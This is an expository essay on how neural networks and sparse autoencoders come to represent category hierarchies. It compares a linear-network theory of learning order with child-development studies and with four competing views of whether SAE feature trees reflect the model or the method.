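In the toy world of four animals and four vehicles, the squared singular values are easy to find. Take an object's total similarity to its own category and subtract its total similarity to one neighbouring category at the same level, counting shared attributes as similarity. The corgi has eight attributes, and shares seven with the poodle, two with each cat and none with any vehicle:

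- Animals against vehicles: (8 + 7 + 2 + 2) − 0 = 19
- Dogs against cats: (8 + 7) − (2 + 2) = 11
- Corgis against poodles: 8 − 7 = 1

The table gives the learning times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, along with those for a network without a hidden layer.

| Mode | Number of modes | Squared singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all eight objects have in common | 1 | 19 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
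| Animals against vehicles | 1 | 19 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Dogs against cats, cars against buses | 2 | 11 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| The two objects within each basic category | 4 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

With a hidden layer, the network learns superordinate distinctions first, basic ones soon after and subordinate ones much later, but without a hidden layer it learns them all at about the same time. The order therefore depends on the kind of learner as well as on the statistics.

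Learning in this order produces temporary mistakes. Suppose "barks" is one of the five dog attributes. The network starts to treat the Siamese cat as an animal before it separates cats from dogs, so its prediction that the cat barks rises to about 0.23. The prediction falls back to zero as the network learns to separate them. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

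Generalization also narrows with training. If the network learns a new fact about corgis when it can tell animals from vehicles but can't make finer distinctions, it extends the fact at full strength to every animal. At the end of training, it extends a new fact about corgis to poodles at a strength of 0.59, to cats at 0.11 and to vehicles at zero.

### Typical members and coherent categories

The same decomposition gives a definition of typicality. An object's typicality for a distinction is its value in the pattern v, which is also a weighted sum of its attributes:

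typicality of object i = (1/s) × Σ u(m) × o(i, m), summed over all attributes m

Here o(i, m) is 1 if the object has attribute m and 0 if it doesn't. This score resembles Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, except that the weights can be negative, so sharing attributes with cats makes a dog less typical. In the toy world, the corgi and the poodle both score 0.50 on the distinction between dogs and cats. If the poodle lost one of the five dog attributes, the corgi would score 0.57 and the poodle 0.51.

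Saxe and colleagues also ask when a network can learn a category at all. They consider a category of K_o objects that share K_f attributes, hidden among N_o objects and N_f attributes. Each shared attribute occurs with probability p within the category, and attributes occur with probability q elsewhere. The category's coherence is

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If a category's coherence, C, is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn it. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 attributes, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a category of 40 blue things that share only their colour has a coherence of 0.22, so the network doesn't learn it. A category of 40 dogs that share ten attributes has a coherence of 2.2, so the network learns it.

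A category that passes the threshold isn't necessarily learned well. The paper describes a category with 40 objects, 40 attributes and a coherence of 1.26 as easily learned, but its formula gives a cosine similarity of only 0.43 between the learned attribute pattern and the true one.

### The basic level is not the strongest

This theory explains why broad distinctions come first, but it doesn't easily explain why the basic level would have any advantage. Saxe and colleagues show that a basic-level distinction can be the strongest if members of different basic categories have opposite attributes. For the regular trees they analyse, their formula implies that this happens only if a dog is less similar to a cat than to a bus, which isn't the case in ordinary attribute lists.

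The basic level is the most distinct when similarity is averaged rather than summed. In the toy world, two kinds of dog share seven attributes, while a dog and a cat share two, a difference of 5. Two animals share 3.7 on average and an animal and a vehicle share none, a difference of 3.7. Two corgis would share eight, only one more than a corgi and a poodle. The singular values favour animals because they sum similarity over all members, and the animal category has more members. Whether a learner finds the basic or the superordinate level first may therefore depend on how much a category's size helps it learn.

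### Training time and dictionary size

The order in which a network learns distinctions is not the same thing as the order in which features appear as an SAE's dictionary grows, although the two coincide in the toy world. For the SAE with one active feature, the gain from each added feature was 19/64 (about 30%) for a superordinate feature, 11/64 (17%) for a basic one and 1/64 (2%) for a subordinate one, where 64 is the table's total squared length.

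But that SAE worked directly on the attributes, whereas real SAEs work on a network's internal activations. In the linear network's hidden layer, each mode contributes s instead of s². The same calculation then gives gains of 22.5, 17.1 and 5.2 points, so the gain falls about threefold below the basic level, instead of elevenfold.

The order in which a network learns categories and the order in which features appear as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows have different causes. Training changes the network, and later distinctions add to earlier ones, so a network that can tell corgis from poodles still separates animals from vehicles. Enlarging the dictionary only changes the description of a finished network, and specific features can replace general ones or keep them from activating. Broad features in a small dictionary are therefore not evidence that the network learned broad categories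 first.

### What children learn first

Children don't follow a single order either. In *Order of Acquisition of Subordinate-, Basic-, and Superordinate-Level Categories*, Mervis and Crisafi (1982) showed children aged two and a half, four, and five and a half a nonsense item and asked which of two others was the same kind of thing. Children could match items at the basic level first, then at the superordinate level, then at the subordinate level. Because the items were invented, familiar names can't explain this order. When adults judged how similar pairs of items were, the levels that children mastered earlier also had more distinct categories. Averages in the toy world give the same order.

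Studies of infants often find the opposite. In *Advancing Downward to the Basic Level*, Mandler and McDonough (2000) acted out simple events with toys, such as washing a plate in a sink. They then gave children the plate, another sink and a bathtub, and watched whether the children used the sink or the bathtub first. With four tasks and eight children in each age group, 14-month-olds chose the right object first 1.25 times on average and the wrong one 1.63 times. For 24-month-olds, the averages were 3.00 and 1.00. The younger children could do the task when the objects differed more (2.63 right, 0.50 wrong), so misunderstanding the task does not explain their errors.

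The results for animals are less clear. On two tasks, 14-month-olds chose the right animal first an average of 1.00 times and the wrong one 0.25 times, but at 19 months both averages were 1.00. Infants' categories also don't always match the levels that adults name. In earlier experiments, infants who had watched a toy dog drink were as likely to give a drink to a cat as to another dog, but they preferred a dog to a bird. Mandler and McDonough suggest that these infants had a category such as land animals.

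Much younger infants can make basic-level distinctions in photographs. By three to four months, they can form categories such as cats and dogs as well as broader ones such as animals and furniture, according to Markson and Spelke (2006), in *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects*. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, argues that infants who can tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats know what these animals look like but not what they are. On her account, concepts come from a separate process that concerns what things do, and the earliest concepts are broad. The trend from broad to basic-level categories also appears outside imitation studies. Younger and Fearing (2000), in *A Global-to-Basic Trend in Early Categorization*, report it in infants of 4 to 10 months who had become familiar with examples from two categories.

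Mandler also objects to the sorting experiment by Rosch and colleagues. A child who separates shirts, chairs and cars may be using the difference between clothing, furniture and vehicles. In a fair test of the basic level, the child would have to separate things from the same superordinate category, such as chairs and tables.

Rogers and McClelland think children distinguish broad kinds before narrower ones but learn names like "dog" before names like "animal". In their reading, infants separate broad kinds at seven to nine months, before they can name things, as long as experimenters control how similar the objects look. By the time children learn words, they already represent dogs and cats quite differently. The singular-value model fits the order in which infants distinguish kinds but doesn't by itself explain the order in which children learn names.

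### What attribute counts leave out

People's categories depend partly on what they want from them, which a table of attributes leaves out. In Barsalou's work, a food is a good example of a diet food if it serves the dieter's goal, not if it resembles other diet foods. Action matters too, since Mandler traces people's first concepts to the roles that things play in events. Communication also influences categories, because people choose names that are useful to a listener.

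Culture can also separate things that share the relevant attributes. Mandler and McDonough point out that we drink from cups and not from cooking pots, although pots are good containers. A network could learn these customs as further attributes, but then its training data would already reflect human choices. Language models in general learn from text in which people have already sorted and named things, so if a model's hierarchy matches the human one, the two may not have arisen independently.

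Two learners may organize identical data differently. Saxe and colleagues show that if two networks both solve a task with the smallest possible weights, they have identical internal similarities between objects, though not identical units. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this result, but networks that start from large ones can learn the same answers with different internal similarities.

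### Predictions about the network

On a pure artefact account, the hierarchy comes from the SAE or from the way researchers score its features. The shared-statistics account, unlike this one, predicts that researchers will find broad distinctions in a network's activations early in training and finer ones later, even without using an SAE. It also predicts that an SAE trained on an early version of the network will lack breed features, however large its dictionary.

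Changing the data should also reorganize the categories, even if the SAE's settings stay the same. Saxe and colleagues give an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. If the canary and the rose gain a shared attribute, such as being brightly coloured, the finer modes group the salmon with the oak, even though the salmon's own attributes haven't changed.

Finally, some domains shouldn't produce a tree. If similarity between items follows a ring, as it might for the months of the year, the theory predicts wave-like patterns around the ring instead of nested categories. If a method found as good a tree in such a domain as in one with nested categories, the tree would be an artifact of the method.

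## Is the hierarchy in the model or made by the method?

Researchers disagree about how much of a feature hierarchy comes from the network's own categories and how much from the method, though few attribute it entirely to either. Four views are common.

### Four views

Peng and colleagues hold that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of properties, which they call atoms. On this view, "dog" and "corgi" are both atoms if the network uses both, and a large enough SAE with a suitable L0 will have a feature for each. If a general feature disappears at some dictionary size, that SAE was too small to give each atom its own feature.

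On the penalty view, the pressure for sparsity produces many of the patterns that look taxonomic. Chanin and colleagues, who explained absorption this way, argue that a feature for "dogs other than corgis" exists because it makes the code sparser. They don't deny that a network represents dogs in general.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, defend a continuum view, in which many properties, such as age or temperature, vary smoothly and trace curves or surfaces in activation space. An SAE covers a curve with features that each respond to one stretch of it. In a larger dictionary, the stretches are shorter and can look like subcategories.

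The resolution view is that no single level of detail is correct. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call an SAE's features "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". They think of feature discovery as dividing that space into categories, which researchers can divide further. Leask and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from stitching and meta-SAEs.

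The table gives what each view seems to predict, although its supporters have not spelled out every cell.

| View | Different random seeds | Higher L0 | Larger dictionary | Changing a parent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | mostly the same features | lost parents return | old features stay, rarer ones join them | affects every child |
| Penalty | similar gaps in the same parents | gaps in parents close | more gaps, as more children get features | misses children with their own features |
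| Continuum | the same curve, cut at different points | more features share each stretch | shorter stretches | affects one stretch of values |
| Resolution | different but useful features | a different division | a finer division | depends on the SAE |

Raising L0 can't separate the atomic view from the penalty view, because both predict that silent parents will fire again.

### Do separate runs find the same features?

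Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using decoder directions and once using encoder rows. A feature counted as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

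Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other SAEs. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

Overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, which fits the resolution view. It also fell as L0 rose, even though absorption becomes rarer at high L0, so absorption probably isn't the main reason runs differ. The unmatched features were not all noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well, but the feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it.

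In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

Removing some stable features from the SAE's code did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team removed more unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of labels for stable features.

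The unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Two SAEs could divide dog-related content differently while describing the same information, just as two different pairs of axes can each locate every point on a sheet of paper. A hierarchy built from those features would then change with the seed even though the network stayed the same.

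Peng and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the training text instead of the seed. Pairs of SAEs trained on different datasets still shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions that capture the most variation in data, shared a median of 1% and at most 15%. Similar text alone can't explain the SAEs' overlap, because it would have raised the overlap between principal components too.

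But stable features aren't necessarily hierarchical. These match rates pool all features, so they don't show whether parents recur more often than children, or whether a matched parent has the same children in both runs. Runs should also agree somewhat if the penalty creates the hierarchy, since they all use the same penalty.

### Features from networks that learned nothing

If an SAE trained on a random network produces features as good as those from a trained network, their quality is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained TopK SAEs on both versions. As a control, they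 gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that the vectors did not identify the words.

They labelled 100 features from each SAE and used a language model to judge from the labels which marked tokens had activated each feature. In the largest model, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, while the control scored near chance. One explanation is that words are already distinct before they enter the network, and random layers preserve the differences. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "dog" even if the network has learned nothing about dogs.

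But the features of trained and random networks were not equally general. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, where many features were tied to one token or a few. A parent feature such as "animal" has to respond to many different words, so this is some evidence that general features depend on what the network has learned. The measurement doesn't test whether features are nested, which would require looking for parents and children in both kinds of network.

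*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, reports similarly mixed results for Pythia-1B. SAEs on the trained network did better than those on a random network in most tests that use known concepts, but only slightly better on labelling, and worse on one test of whether researchers can target a concept selectively. Simple classifiers reached 84% accuracy on the random network's own activations, compared with 94% on the trained network's. Much of the information needed for these tests is therefore available without training the network.

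Korznikov and colleagues left the trained network unchanged and randomized part of the SAE. In some versions, they fixed the decoder directions or the encoder at random values. In another, they trained the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the network (0.73 against 0.72).

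These results are a strong reason to distrust the standard scores, but the cosine limit still leaves room to learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a meaningful one. A completely random SAE did worse in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), where changing its features had no interpretable effect on the output of Gemma 2 9B, even in late layers.

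### Artificial data with a known hierarchy

With artificial data, researchers can check an SAE against the right answer. In small examples, such as the one with four properties that Chanin and colleagues used, SAEs showed clear absorption when one property was nested in another. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a larger set of 256 properties packed into 64 dimensions. He arranged them in 128 pairs and varied how many were nested, meaning that the child occurred only with its parent. He trained 200 ReLU SAEs across ten combinations of nesting, penalty strength and dictionary size.

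An SAE succeeded if every property had its own feature with a cosine of at least 0.95. None of the 200 SAEs succeeded, and none contained a merged feature, meaning one that combines two properties, as the absorbing "corgi" feature does. Plascencia trained a further 3,300 SAEs with a faster method on every combination in the design, and none of those succeeded or contained a merged feature either.

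The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly. In the setting with the best-aligned features among the smaller dictionaries, the SAE used about 115 features to reconstruct an average input, which contained only about six properties. The median cosine similarity between a property and its closest feature was only 0.73.

The absence of merging seems to count against the penalty view, though its supporters could reply that the penalty never produced a sparse code here, so the features had little to absorb. The atomic view has a similar defence, because its theorems assume a suitable L0 and these SAEs used far more features per input than the data required. The SAEs also failed when there were no nested pairs, so hierarchy wasn't the cause. Nesting changed the results very little, but its separate effect is hard to judge because nested children were also 32 times rarer than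 other properties.

The experiment matters most for arguments about ideal SAEs, including the result that a fully nested parent and child with different directions can't both be stable, because these arguments describe the lowest loss an SAE could reach, and training may not reach it. The experiment used only one fixed set of directions and the basic ReLU design. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered far more than other designs.

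### When is a feature atomic?

If a large dictionary has a feature for "tree", a researcher needs some way to decide whether "tree" is a basic unit or a convenient mixture. Peng and colleagues propose a criterion for whole dictionaries. Suppose the network's activations are exactly

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a property's direction, and each z is its strength in input x. At most K of the M strengths are above zero. Suppose also that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that inputs include every combination of K properties in varied amounts. The team proves that no other exact dictionary can use fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K on some inputs.

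In their illustration, a person always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" plus another word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work in every case. For the same reason, the colours and shapes in the earlier example should eventually get separate features if inputs sometimes contain one without the other.

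A taxonomy breaks the condition about combinations, because the content specific to corgis never occurs without dog content. The two directions are then no longer unique. With p for dogs and c for what distinguishes corgis, the following holds for any number m:

z_dog p + z_corgi c = (z_dog + m z_corgi) p + z_corgi (c − mp)

If both strengths are 1 and m is −1, the dog feature's activation is zero and the corgi feature points along c + p, which is absorption. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child's strength can exceed its parent's. Absorption would then sometimes require a negative dog activation, which an SAE can't produce. Their theorem about hierarchies therefore depends on how strongly a network represents specific content compared with general content.

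As a practical test, they also suggest checking whether parent features return in large dictionaries. One of their examples comes from SAEs on Gemini's embedding model. The table shows how often the broad feature for words beginning with "a" fired on four narrower groups.

| Features in the dictionary | L0 | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
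| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and their directions contained some of the general "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the broad feature and the narrow ones fired together. The median cosine between the directions of features for different word openings also fell, from 0.14 in a dictionary of about 32,000 features to 0.01 in the largest, where the directions were nearly perpendicular. We would expect this if the narrow features no longer contained the shared content.

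However, L0 quadrupled between the middle row and the last. When the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest, the gap disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active features. This supports the penalty view's explanation of why parents go missing. It also supports the atomic view's claim that the parent was in the network all along, since changing only the SAE brought it back.

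A supporter of the resolution view can answer that about 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries did not persist in every larger one, and that no real SAE meets the theorem's requirement of an exact copy. The theorem also compares complete dictionaries, so it does not directly certify any single feature. The tests used embedding models, which represent whole texts, whereas most SAE research studies the internal layers of models that predict the next token.

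### Pieces of a curve

The atomic view treats a property as one direction with a strength. Bhalla and colleagues looked for properties in Llama 3.1 8B that don't fit this description. They gave the model sentences that differed only in one value, such as an age, a temperature or a day of the week, and the activations traced smooth curves. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the curve affects what the model does.

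They then trained SAEs of five types on the same layer, with L0 values of 64, 128 and 256. In all five types, different features responded to different stretches of a curve, and several often covered the same stretch. None achieved the ideal, in which a small fixed group of features describes the whole curve, with their activations rising and falling along it.

The features for years show why such pieces can resemble a taxonomy without being one. Some features responded to a decade, which contains its years as a category contains its members. Others responded to the last digit of the year, so they fired for one year in every decade. Each year belongs to both a decade and a last-digit group, and neither grouping contains the other.

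Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some splitting of this kind is unavoidable. If a property fills d dimensions and at most k features can be active for it, with k less than d, the number of features needed is at least proportional to

(1 ÷ permitted error)^((d − k)/k)

If only one feature can be active at a time, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of features needed to represent a two-dimensional property and quadruples it for a three-dimensional one. If d features can be active at once, d features are enough to reconstruct a d-dimensional property exactly.

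Even then, a penalty on activations favours extra features, because one feature that points directly at a position on the curve incurs a smaller penalty than two that jointly represent it. The same reduction in penalty produced "blue square", but here the new feature corresponds only to a position on the curve. The continuum and penalty views are therefore compatible, because the curve is in the network and the penalty favours dividing it into separate features. The proof about the penalty doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

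Dalili and Mahdavi also built an SAE whose units are small groups of directions instead of single directions. It had less absorption than standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but its reconstructions were less accurate in the GPT-2 comparison with equal resources.

The continuum view offers a natural explanation for the results on random seeds. A curve can be cut in many equally good ways, so different runs should divide it into different pieces that cover the same region, as Gerasimov and colleagues found. The view is weaker as an account of taxonomies because its examples are ages, years and colours, which vary smoothly, whereas there are few animals between a dog and a cat. If categories have gaps between them, every run should place its boundaries in those gaps, and features for dogs should be more stable across runs than features for stretches of time. Comparing the two directly would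 show how far the continuum view applies.

### What each encoder can find

An SAE can also miss a structure because its encoder has the wrong form. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each design works best if the network arranges its concepts in a particular way. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK feature fires only if its activation is among the k largest, which allows more flexible boundaries. But TopK uses the same number of features on every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

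Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the cases that may be hard to separate with flat boundaries. Their SAE design, which drops both restrictions, recovered concepts that standard SAEs missed. They conclude that an SAE determines which concepts a researcher can detect.

An encoder can create nesting as well as hide it. Suppose a network represents brightness along one direction, and two ReLU features respond to that direction, one firing above 2 and the other above 5. Every input that activates the higher-threshold feature also activates the other, so the pair passes the coverage test perfectly, even though "very bright" is only a position on a scale.

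Grandien and colleagues' comparison fits this argument, since the depth of the hierarchy varied widely among six designs trained on the same activations. But the argument doesn't imply that all results are equally arbitrary. If designs with different assumptions produced the same parent and child features, the agreement would be hard to attribute to any one encoder.

### Changing the parent

Most of the evidence so far describes activations. A more direct test, suggested for imposed trees, is to change the parent and see whether behaviour changes on all its children.

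Chanin and colleagues' work on spelling is the closest result, and it fits two of the views. Their edits to first-letter features changed Gemma's answer for only some words, as the penalty view predicts. But Gemma still used the general "starts with S" direction for "short" even though the SAE's general feature did not activate, which fits the atomic view.

Park and colleagues' edit to a category direction is weaker evidence, because its result follows largely from how they fitted the direction. Bhalla and colleagues' experiment with the days of the week is about movement between neighbours, not between a category and its members.

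Two features from different sparse autoencoder runs may point in similar directions and still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests for this in the image model DINOv2 by removing each feature in a matched pair and comparing the changes in output. The share of matched pairs with the same effect rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A parent feature that passed this test in several runs would be a much better candidate for something the network uses than one that matched only in direction.

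None of these results covers a category together with its subcategories, such as dogs and their breeds. To test this, a researcher would need to weaken the "dog" feature, separately weaken the general dog direction, and record how each edit affects each breed. The two edits should have different effects on breeds that have their own features. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length, and with features from an SAE with random parts, would show how much of the effect would come from any edit at all.

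### A hierarchy need not be a human one

The four views are about where a hierarchy comes from, which is a separate question from whether it resembles the one people use. For example, Gemma uses first letters, and the words that begin with "ab" are a strict subset of those that begin with "a". That hierarchy is real in the model's task, but people don't sort things into kinds by spelling. Conversely, features could match everyday categories in photographs just because members of a category look alike, even if the network never used the general category in its decisions.

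Peng and colleagues suggest that people and networks may settle on the same concepts if both need to describe many situations with few concepts at a time. They point to basic words, such as "river", "red" and "to drink", that linguists find in nearly all languages. They also compared their largest dictionaries for two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features (8%) had closely matching activations, and about 27,000 matched under a looser standard.

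Two networks can agree because both learned from human writing, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about people. The extracted hierarchies also mix relationships that people keep apart. One runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. Another runs from music to jazz, which is a kind of music, and then to John Coltrane, who played jazz.

Proving the atomic view would not show that the hierarchy is human-like in the ways psychologists measure. A dictionary that recovered every atom would have features for animal, dog and corgi, but nothing to mark "dog" as the level at which people prefer to name things.
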